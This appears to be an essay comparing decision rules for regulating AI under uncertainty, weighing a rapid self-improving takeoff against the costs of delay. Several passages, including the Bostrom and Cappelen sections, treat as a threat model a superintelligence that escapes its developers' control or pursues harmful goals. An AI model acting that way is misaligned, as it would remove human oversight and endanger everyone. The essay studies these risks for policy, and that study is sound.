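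Maximin does not always favour intervention either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's side effects on animals that drink the water count as −5. The worst outcome is −17 if people treat the lake and −12 if they don't, so maximin favours leaving it alone. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the most people can regret is 5 if they treat the lake and 7 if they don't. Hansson thinks maximin gives the truly precautionary answer. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, partly because it gives some weight to the benefits that people forgo. By the same reasoning,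 a supporter of maximin who wants to slow AI down must be confident that a slowdown would work, because if it failed completely, people would suffer both the catastrophe and the harm from the delay.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Few people would use maximin for every decision, so its defenders restrict it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did so in a 2006 article that Sunstein discusses at length. Gardiner imagined a choice between option A, which leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either getting $50 or being slapped on the wrist. Someone who doesn't know the odds has good reason to choose B. Sunstein adds that A might look better if the $100 and the slap were each 99.99999% certain.

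Gardiner adapted three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added one about realism. As Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, maximin is reasonable when:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable outcomes.
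4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

His everyday example was buying insurance. He also thought there was a reasonable case for applying the rule to climate change and genetically modified crops.

AI meets the third condition most clearly, since almost everyone would find it unacceptable to lose control permanently to a machine with harmful goals. The fourth condition requires the outcome to be minimally plausible, and measurements showing that AI is used in AI research help a foom meet it. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is judging its probability to be tiny, so people cannot apply Gardiner's version of maximin in complete ignorance of the odds.

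The first condition holds only in part. Sunstein distinguishes "pure" uncertainty, where people can say nothing about the probability, from "bounded" uncertainty, where they know it lies within some range. He thinks pure uncertainty is fairly rare in regulation. With bounded uncertainty, people can sometimes decide without maximin. On the original payoffs, a government that knew only that the chance of a foom was between 10% and 60% should go slow, and one that knew it was between 1% and 5% could proceed, because each range lies entirely on one side of the 7% threshold. Researchers have not established either range, so the condition is close enough to being met, although better measurement of the feedback in AI research could change that.

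The second condition is much harder to meet. In the payoff table, maximin guarantees only −20, and the best outcome is 30 units above that. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Jones's model suggests that someone who expects only wealth from AI might care little about the gains, but someone who expects it to double human lifespans would care a great deal. The condition is easier to accept for a short delay than for a ban, because most of the gains would still arrive after a delay, though people who died during it would miss them.

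The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the second condition to hold when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. The size of AI's benefits would then be irrelevant. This reading would also bring back the difficulty with infinite losses, because people would have to refuse every benefit that carried any credible chance of catastrophe.

Sunstein warns that the second condition can make the argument trivial. If people can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for $1, they should pay, and they don't need a philosophical principle to tell them so. If removing the danger would be very expensive, the condition fails and Gardiner's argument no longer supports maximin. Most real disputes about regulation, including those about AI, involve large costs. Sunstein also remarks that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, to which philosophers once applied this reasoning,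 now look like badly dated examples. Defenders of maximin misjudged these technologies even though they had carefully stated when to use it.

Other critics doubt that any single rule would be enough. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that no one formula captures the variety of precautionary practices in navigation.

The philosopher Rupert Read, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on ruin with Taleb, asks for less evidence than Gardiner does. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he argues that when the possible gain is small and the possible loss has no clear limit, people can decide from the payoffs alone, without detailed models. He was writing about greenhouse gases. The argument is valid when the gain is small, but the size of the gain from AI is one of the main things in dispute.

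### Harsanyi's objection

Rawls used maximin to work out what a just society would look like, and economists criticized him for it. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that the rule leads to absurd decisions. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers, one tedious and badly paid in the city, the other interesting and well paid in Chicago. To take the better job she would have to fly, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death, so under maximin she must stay in New York, however safe the flight.

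The payoff table has the same feature. Suppose researchers proved that the chance of a foom was one in a million. Proceeding would have an expected value of almost 10, against almost 4 for going slow, but a government following maximin would still go slow. It would do so even if success were worth a million units instead of 10, because under maximin the worst outcome decides the choice, however unlikely it is.

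Gardiner's conditions answer the example about jobs well. Airlines know how often planes crash, and the job-seeker cares a great deal about the better job, so neither of the first two conditions holds. Harsanyi showed that maximin is a bad general rule, and Rawls and Gardiner both accept this.

Economists also object that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk, since people who follow it will refuse any gain, however large, that lowers the guaranteed minimum even slightly. Sunstein replies that this objection makes sense only if people have probabilities. Economists who reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty infer probabilities from people's choices. Sunstein answers that by this standard his two Labradors have probabilities too, since they make decisions about cars, strangers and mysterious noises. An observer could work out the odds implied by a dog's behaviour, but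 this would not show that the dog had good information about traffic.

That reply defends maximin only under pure uncertainty. Sunstein accepts that the objection has force if people know, for example, that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%. He also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds and many serious harms with known probabilities, some as high as 90%. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the other harms. A government worried about a rapid AI takeoff must also spend money on other dangers, and maximin does not help it divide the budget.

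Under maximin, making a catastrophe less likely also doesn't count as an improvement. In the payoff table, going slow raises the worst outcome from −100 to −20, but many real precautions lower the chance of losing control without making the worst outcome any less bad. If the worst case is −100 under both options, maximin provides no reason to prefer a policy that cuts the danger from 10% to 1%.

### Ellsberg's urns and ranges of probability

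Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The standard demonstrations come from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. In one, the first urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the second holds an unknown mixture of the two. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. Red and black can't both be less likely in the second urn, so, as the teaching site EconPort points out, an observer cannot infer probabilities from these choices.

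Another version uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Siniscalchi, in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describes two choices between bets that each pay $10. In the first, most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on green. In the second, most prefer a bet on "green or blue" to a bet on "red or blue". Nobody who assigns ordinary probabilities can have both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than green and the second implies the reverse, since blue adds the same probability to both bets.

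Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that people who choose this way do so deliberately and that a definite rule can describe their behaviour. It is unclear how common this behaviour is. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, ran an experiment of this kind and found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary phenomenon. Even if many people dislike unknown odds, that does not show that a government should pay extra to avoid them.

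In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler expressed ambiguity aversion as a precise rule. A person starts with a range of probabilities she considers reasonable. She works out the expected value of each option at every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the three-colour urn, a bet on red is worth $3.33 whatever the mixture, while a bet on green could be worth nothing. "Green or blue" is always worth $6.67, while "red or blue" could be worth as little as $3.33. The rule therefore selects red and "green or blue", which are the popular choices.

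Suppose that a government considers any foom probability between 1% and 20% reasonable. The original payoffs give these expected values:

| | Foom at 1% | Foom at 20% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 8.9 | −12 | −12 |
| Go slow | 3.76 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The government goes slow. If evidence narrowed the range to between 1% and 5%, the lowest values would be 4.5 for proceeding and 2.8 for going slow, so the government would proceed. This rule is a large improvement on maximin, because research can change the decision and reducing the danger counts in a policy's favor.

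A weaker form of Harsanyi's objection still applies. Both options get worse as a foom becomes more likely, so only the top of the range matters, and a range of 1% to 20% gives the same answer as one of 19% to 20%. If the government built its range from forecasts, a single forecaster who said 20% could determine the policy however many others said 1%. The government could instead give some weight to each end of the range, as Hurwicz did with the best and worst outcomes. Proceeding would then be the better option if the optimistic end received more than about 0.69 of the weight. But someone would have to justify both that weight and the range, and nobody has derived a range of 1% to 20% from the evidence about self-improvement.

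### Giving bad outcomes more weight

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) argues that even when people know the probabilities, they can reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than those probabilities alone would justify. Someone choosing between law school and a small chance of success as a musician has only one life, so they won't get the average result of many. Buchak's method starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the improvement a better outcome would bring, multiplied by a function of the probability of that improvement instead of the probability itself.

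One cautious function she uses as an illustration is the square. Applied to the payoff table, where p is again the chance of a foom, it gives

Proceed: −100 + 110(1 − p)²
Go slow: −20 + 24(1 − p)²

Proceeding is now better only if p is below about 3.6%, roughly half the earlier threshold. At 5%, a government that squares the probabilities goes slow, while one that maximises expected value proceeds. At 1%, both proceed. This rule still gives some weight to very good outcomes, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the danger, which it never can under maximin.

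Buchak allows a wide range of attitudes to risk but not every attitude. If the would-be musician had a 98% chance of success, and valued a career in music ten times as much as one in law, choosing law would be overcautious. Luck tends to even out over many small gambles, so attitudes to risk make the most difference in a single gamble with very unequal outcomes. A foom would be an extreme case.

She adds a moral principle that policymakers who don't know how much risk someone would accept should take a risk on that person's behalf only if every reasonable person would take it. She applies this to future generations and the climate. It also seems relevant to an AI company whose experiments could affect everyone, since the founders can infer little about the public's willingness to take risks from their own.

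In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion does. One advantage is that risk avoidance would still give people a reason for caution once the odds were known. The disadvantage for AI is that her formula needs a probability. A government could apply the formula at each end of a range of probabilities, but would still have to defend the range.

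### How writers on AI use these rules

Tokson calls AI a "prime example" of a technology that suits maximin. He argues that when a new technology poses a non-trivial risk of catastrophe with uncertain odds, policymakers can maximise welfare by choosing the policy with the best worst case. He does not prove this, and Harsanyi's job-seeker example shows how maximin can reduce welfare. Tokson also grants that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it blocked probably outweighed the harms. This concession is sensible, but a strict follower of maximin could not make it, because it relies on a cost-benefit test.

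Maximin also does not support SB 1047, the California bill that he welcomes as a small step in the right direction. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. If those requirements could fail, the worst case was the same with the bill as without it. Its supporters needed to argue that it would make a catastrophe less likely without imposing unreasonable burdens.

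In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that rational people facing this uncertainty should follow "scientific decision theory, which leads to the precautionary principle". This conclusion is too hasty, because the rules of decision theory disagree once the payoffs change. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes the same problem in American regulation, which has relied on cost-benefit analysis since 1981, and notes that decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes.

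In his more detailed argument, Bengio thinks that quickly doubling life expectancy would not be worth the risk of everyone dying, and that it may be better to cure cancer a little later and use the time to learn how to control AI. He cites AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, though he says that such polls alone are not enough to decide policy. If the chance of a foom in the payoff table were 5%, expected value would favour proceeding. At that same probability, it would strongly favour going slow if the loss from proceeding into a foom were 1,000 instead of 100, and the larger figure is surely closer for extinction. Bengio's proposed delay is easier to defend than giving up advanced AI for good, but he has not shown that the extra time would make AI safe enough to justify the delay.

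Sunstein has been more critical of maximin than either of them. In *Maximin* (2020), he says it is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce wellbeing, but he makes exceptions, including when regulators cannot assign probabilities. In the 2024 article, he says regulators should ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

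He illustrates this with two options, one with outcomes from −5 to 10 and the other with outcomes from −6 to 15. If the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, the second looks better, but if it is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes much more attractive. In the table about AI, going slow saves 80 units if there is a foom and gives up 6 if there isn't, so his approach would favour caution. The case for caution would be less clear if success were worth 100. He also warns regulators not to overlook technologies that might bring "miracles".

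Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He accepts that people may take too many precautions, since they will sleep better. But he says that decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases, and he does not estimate what strong measures against AI would cost, though his second question requires this.

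## The objection that uncertainty cuts both ways

Strong measures against AI might also do great harm, and nobody can calculate the probability of that harm either. Critics of the precautionary argument use this point to support three objections. The first is that ignorance about the future gives no reason to single out a rapid takeoff from everything else that might happen. The second is that a delay could be as disastrous as a rapid takeoff. The third is that caution would increase the danger, because careless developers would take the lead or because failures would come later and be larger.

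These objections need separate answers because they concern different parts of the C/L test, under which a precaution must lower the probability of catastrophe from p to q by more than C/L. An objection from ignorance concerns p. The harm done by delay is part of C. If caution backfires, p − q is negative, and the precaution would not be worth taking even if C were zero.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

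The economist Tyler Cowen presents the case from ignorance in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on his blog Marginal Revolution. He points out that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what changes they would bring. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have it again. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".

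He also argues that people become pessimistic when they reason about the future from a blank slate. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so they find it easier to describe a disaster than how a society would adapt, and they become gloomier the longer they reason this way.

The strongest form of this objection is about evidence. A detailed story about a foom is not evidence that a foom will happen, and someone who had spent as many years imagining a plague that only AI could stop might find the plague just as believable. Long arguments can also fail at many steps. Cowen complains about nine-part arguments, and if each of nine steps is 80% likely given the earlier ones, there is only a 13% chance that all nine are true. That is a good reason to doubt the conclusion but not to ignore it, because under the original payoffs in the last section, a 13% chance of a foom would still favour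 going slow.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He defined the fallacy as inferring that a situation will turn out fine because it is completely uncertain. In his example, astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what to expect, but they would not conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

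Alexander's starship is a good counterexample to the claim that every possibility is remote, but it is less fair as a summary of Cowen's essay, because he does not rely on uncertainty alone. He considers whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and answers that people cannot stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. Cowen, who has funded some research on making AI safe, also expects great benefits from it. The starship example doesn't address these claims about what would happen without AI.

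### Reference classes and lists of scenarios

Alexander considers whether past cases could justify Cowen's calm. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture began, and none has killed everyone. From that record, Laplace's formula gives a probability of about 1% that the next invention will. But an ancestral human species has also given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and on Alexander's account the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. With twelve extinctions in twelve cases, the same formula gives a probability of 13/14, or about 93%, that the next more intelligent successor will do the same.

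Neither reference class is a safe guide. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, and an ancestral species can disappear by gradually evolving into its successor. LessWrong users call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". Alexander says, correctly, that Cowen would need a reason to prefer one class to another. Alexander also needs a reason for his own estimate of a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, which he says he reached after much thought but does not derive in the post.

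One could also defend Cowen by listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving each a probability of 1%. Alexander does this for the starship. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, long dead, or in need of uranium, and the chance that they kill everyone seems to shrink with every harmless story he adds. He objects that the stories are not equally specific or equally likely. In one, the aliens' religion obliges them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years.

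Cowen's phrase about specific scenarios is also consistent with a high overall risk. Any particular five-card poker hand has a probability of about one in 2.6 million, yet about half of all hands contain at least a pair. Similarly, each detailed story in which people lose control of AI may be very improbable while the chance that one of them comes true is large. A list of such stories does not show how large that chance is.

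### Whether total ignorance means 50%

Alexander also proposes that someone with total uncertainty about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different figure needs a specific reason. This is sensible for nonsense words, because nobody has a reason to think the statement more likely than its denial. *Probability is in the Mind* contains a similar example, in which someone knows that a coin is biased but not in which direction. Before the first toss, she has no reason to favour heads over tails, so she should give each a probability of 50%.

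A foom and its absence are not interchangeable in this way. At most one of these statements can be true: AI will destroy humanity, AI will make everyone rich and safe, or AI will change very little. Applying Alexander's rule to each would give probabilities that add up to 150%. Giving each a probability of one third would avoid the contradiction, but the last section showed that the answer depends on how we divide up the possible futures.

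The difficulty is even clearer with quantities. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a takeoff will last between 1 and 100 months, and wants to estimate the probability that it will last less than 10. She could treat all durations as equally likely, or all speeds, where speed is the share of the takeoff that happens in a month and so ranges from 1% to 100%.

| What the forecaster spreads her belief evenly over | Chance of a takeoff under 10 months |
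|---|---|
| Durations in months | 9% |
| Durations on a logarithmic scale | 50% |
| Speeds | 91% |

All three rows express the same ignorance. A person can agree with Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that it makes sense to assign probabilities to one-time events, and still deny that ignorance alone determines those probabilities.

Alexander can answer Cowen without the rule. His more useful complaint is that "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%. With the original payoffs, going slow is better at 33% and proceeding is better at 5%, so a critic of precaution has to say which probability they mean.

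Cowen is right that ignorance is no reason to give a rapid takeoff special weight, and Alexander is right that we can't infer safety from ignorance. A rapid takeoff differs from the aliens with gingerbread because there is evidence that AI already helps with AI research. This evidence is limited, but without it Cowen's objection would succeed.

### Precaution against precaution

Sunstein argues more generally that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. Nobody has proved that it would be safe to build a self-improving AI, or to refuse to build one, since without it people might lack the means to stop a pandemic. A rule that permits only what has been shown to be harmless would therefore forbid both.

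The objection is decisive against a strict demand for proof of safety. It is weaker against the rule that a credible threat is a reason to act, because people can have reasons on both sides and weigh them. But they then have to study the harms of caution as carefully as the harms of AI, and the precautionary principle can no longer settle the question by itself.

The philosopher Christian Munthe, in *The Price of Precaution*, accepts that the reason for precaution "cuts both ways". AI, like geoengineering and space technology, may be needed to prevent other extreme risks. Money spent on a doubtful danger can't be spent on better-understood ones, and investigating a danger has its own costs and risks. Munthe calls these the price of precaution and asks how high a price is reasonable.

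Munthe sets two limits on how much weight to give a risk of harm. At the lower limit, which he calls risk neutrality, a 1% risk of killing a million people counts exactly as much as a 1% chance of saving a million. He considers giving the risk any less weight irresponsible. At the upper limit, people take so many precautions that they can't make decisions at all. Munthe favours giving harm some extra weight. If one option offers the people affected an acceptable mix of risks and chances, he thinks larger benefits do less to justify a riskier one. Applied to AI, this would depend on whose situation counts as acceptable, because a healthy person in a rich country has a tolerable alternative to superintelligence and someone dying of cancer may not.

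The philosopher Max More formulated a rival principle after a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a group that promotes using technology to extend human life and abilities. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They must count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with proven dangers before hypothetical ones. They may consider restrictions only when a possible harm is severe and significantly probable.

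More identifies a real fault in some precautionary reasoning, which includes the deaths a technology might cause but leaves out the deaths that occur for lack of it. His example is a campaign against traces of pesticide in food. Its supporters seem not to have considered that restricting pesticides might itself increase cancer. His principle would be a reasonable guide for most uses of AI.

Max More's proactionary principle is a poor guide to a rapid AI takeoff. If nobody can calculate the probability of a takeoff, regulators could never meet More's burden of proof by showing that it is significant, just as a company could never meet the opposite burden by showing that it is negligible. His priorities also conflict in this case. He ranks immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones, but he also ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones, and a takeoff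 would be both uncertain and irreversible. He prefers compensation and repair to prohibition, but neither would be possible after a permanent loss of control.

*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) compares the precautionary and proactionary principles and suggests that how much people want to know before acting depends on what they stand to gain or lose. In its example, companies profit from producing fossil fuels without bearing the full burden of contamination, while people whose water is at risk have more reason to wait. AI companies likewise take much of the profit while everyone shares the danger of a rapid takeoff, but the sick and the old would lose most from a delay.

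### A disaster that only fast AI could prevent

We can express Sunstein's charge exactly in the payoff table by adding a third possibility, a disaster that people can avert only if they have developed AI quickly.

| | Foom | No foom | Disaster that only fast AI averts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | +10 | 0 |
| Go slow | −20 | +4 | −100 |

Maximin no longer favours going slow, because the worst outcome of each option is −100. A common refinement breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes. These are 0 for proceeding and −20 for going slow, so this rule favours proceeding. Minimax regret also favours proceeding, because a government that proceeds can regret its choice by at most 80, if there is a foom, while one that goes slow can regret it by 100, if the other disaster comes.

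This result is a serious problem for anyone who defends caution with these rules alone, because a single imagined disaster reverses the recommendation. But a supporter of caution could reverse it again by imagining a fourth possibility, such as a weapon that would exist only because AI had advanced quickly. Neither side can win by adding possibilities without saying how likely they are.

If p is the chance of a foom and d the chance of the disaster that only fast AI averts, the expected values are

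Proceed: 10 − 110p − 10d
Go slow: 4 − 24p − 104d

Going slow is better if p is above (6 + 94d)/86. This threshold is 7% when d is zero, as before, and about 18% when d is 10%, so a large enough d would defeat the case for caution.

For a short delay, d is probably small. The disaster would have to arrive when the delay mattered, faster AI would have to be able to stop it, and there would have to be no other way to stop it. With invented probabilities of 1%, 20% and 50% for these conditions, d would be 0.1% and the threshold would rise only from 7.0% to 7.1%. A permanent ban is harder to defend, because over centuries there would be far more time for such a disaster to arrive.

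### The cost of a year's delay

Ordinary deaths are a harm of delay that people can count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reports 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a safe superintelligence would end all deaths. During a year's delay, 0.76% of the people now alive would die, whereas a catastrophe would kill all of them. C/L is therefore 0.0076, and the delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.76 percentage points. A year of safety research would have to remove about a thirteenth of a 10% risk, or more than a third of a 2% risk. If the risk starts below 0.76%, the delay is not worth the lives lost, even if the research removes the whole risk.

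The threshold falls by half if AI would prevent only half of all deaths. It falls much further if extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive because it also prevents future generations from existing. If that makes extinction ten times as bad, the threshold is 0.076 percentage points. A slow rollout makes less difference than it might seem, because even if cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would still make them arrive a year later.

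In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had earlier compared the risk from AI with the danger of waiting. On his model, people should wait only while safety research raises their chance of surviving the arrival of AGI faster than other dangers threaten to wipe them out. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he noted that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk.

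### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette. A better comparison, he argues, is risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He deliberately considers only the interests of people now alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly risk of death would be about 0.07% and life expectancy about 1,400 years. With a probability x that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy if

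(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, so it is no argument against waiting. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and k the yearly rate at which the risk falls. Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but more people die first. On his assumptions, the gain and the loss balance when the risk has fallen to

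(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people would wait to launch until the chance of killing everyone fell to about 19%. Those who started with a 20% risk would wait eight months, and those who started with 50% would wait a little over nine years. If research halved the risk each year, they would wait until it was about 3.4%, which would take two and a half years from 20%.

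These waiting times depend heavily on the assumption of a constant death rate. Bostrom sets that rate, m₀, at one in 40, or 2.5% a year, to give people 40 more years on average. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a current rate of only 0.76%, because most deaths come late in life. With that rate in the formula, people should wait until the risk is about 6%. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the wait is about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, which would shorten the wait somewhat, but it would still last years.

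Bostrom tests other changes. In the same case, where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, people who care 3% less about each later year should wait 2.6 years instead of eight months. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch at once. If each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, they should wait about a year. He adds that if doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait as long as fifty years.

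He suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Researchers could learn most about safety once they had the system to study, so a few months of delay at that point would reduce the risk more than the same delay earlier. This is a good reason to save some of the delay for later. But the plan assumes that people can stop between building the system and releasing its full abilities. In a foom, the system could become uncontrollable while its developers were still using it for research, before anyone had decided to deploy it.

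### Critics of the surgery comparison

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of leaving out most of what matters. Bostrom's earlier work gave great weight to people in the far future, and Häggström thinks a paper that sets them aside will still encourage people to hurry. He also doubts that its calculations reflect what living people want. Most people, he argues, would not accept a 95% chance of being killed by AI, or even a 1% chance, in exchange for living to 1,000. He adds that a surgeon operates only with consent, and he would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since that would amount to a ban.

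Readers on LessWrong also debated *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One objected that counting years of healthy life leaves out much of what people value, such as the world's survival. Bostrom replied that he does not think only existing people's interests matter, but that these interests may be one part of a more plausible view and are worth studying separately. Another reader argued that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. In the exchange that followed, someone doubted that most people care strongly about distant generations, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

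The survey and the birth rates show that people care little about the far future in daily life, not that they would knowingly risk ending it. Häggström's point about consent is stronger, and it does not depend on how many people might live in the future. A patient who refuses an operation risks only her own life, while a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but it does show that a long delay is a real sacrifice for people now alive, which defenders of precaution should include in C.

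### Handing the lead to careless developers

A delay can also fail to make AI safer. Cowen warns that if Americans wait, they will get "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem", and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. The general argument is that delay slows only cautious developers, so someone else will build the first dangerous system.

Some invented figures show when slowing down would increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first, a careless rival has a 15% chance if it does, and the rival has a 20% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%. If the careful developer slows down, its own risk falls to 2%, but the rival's chance of finishing first rises to 60%. The precaution therefore increases the total risk to 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 15%, or 9.8%. With these risks,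 slowing down reduces the total only if the rival's chance of finishing first stays below about 38%.

The argument is therefore strong when the race is close and the rival is much more dangerous, but weak when the leader has time to spare. According to Bostrom, one of the more attractive kinds of pause is one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to work on safety, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He notes that current leads are only a few months, which limits what such a pause could achieve.

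Every developer can also make this argument about the others. If each believes it is the careful one, all will hurry, and the total risk will be higher than if they had all slowed down. A developer that cites a careless rival should be able to say what it does more safely and how much this reduces the risk. Even then, the argument counts only against one developer slowing down alone, and does not show that a slowdown binding on every developer would increase the danger.

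Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. People might pause too early, see no danger, and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Military projects might be exempt, or governments might need oppressive powers to enforce the rules. A pause that covered only the training of new models could also cause the rapid takeoff that its supporters feared. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, progress could be explosive when the pause ended.

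### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures themselves might be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. If the friend gives it to her, she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall will kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

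They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. People should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if they provide safety measures than if they don't.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that they should not provide the safety measures. A failure here is an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present their conclusion as a puzzle and ask people who reject it to say which premise is false.

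The first premise has some support. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argued that every security system eventually fails, and that one failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. Cappelen and colleagues add that safety depends on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety needs very fine control, while random exertions of power are enough to do damage. Cowen used this asymmetry between creating and destroying to explain why people are too pessimistic, but it may also hold for AI and justify some of their pessimism.

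Even so, "eventually" is weaker than the argument needs. If people learn from each system and the chance of failure falls fast enough, they may never have a catastrophic failure. The second premise also has a limit, since a climber who is already high enough to die from a fall does not suffer more by falling from higher up. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI might do worse than kill everyone, but they accept that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only below that maximum.

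A small invented model shows how much depends on what people do after a failure. Suppose AI passes through three levels of power, and a failure causes 1 unit of damage at the lowest level, 10 at the next and 100 at the highest. Safety measures lower the chance of failure at every level.

| Chance of failure at each level | Expected damage if people stop after the first failure | Expected damage if they always continue |
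|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.5 | 55.5 |
| 25% | 16.2 | 27.8 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 11.1 |

If an early failure makes people stop developing AI, lowering the chance of failure from 50% to 25% slightly increases the expected damage, because AI is more likely to reach the highest level before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues would predict this result. Lowering the chance from 50% to 10% reduces the expected damage. If people continue after every failure, safety measures always help. The argument is therefore strongest against partial safety measures, and it works only if a small disaster would be a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger in time to act.

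Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case like the one in the right-hand column. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now hit first, but it is obviously right because 2,000 fewer people die in total. They reply that nobody can be sure that later AI disasters are unavoidable, and that an early one might help to prevent them. They accept that this makes the question complicated.

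The argument does not support developing AI at full speed. Chalk lets a climber go higher before she falls, and some safety measures may likewise let AI become more powerful before it fails. Limiting AI's power is instead like keeping the climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow. Their reasoning counts against a laboratory that uses modest safety measures to justify building more powerful systems. It also assumes that AI will go through a period when its failures are survivable, and a rapid takeoff might leave little time for that.

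### When the two sides balance

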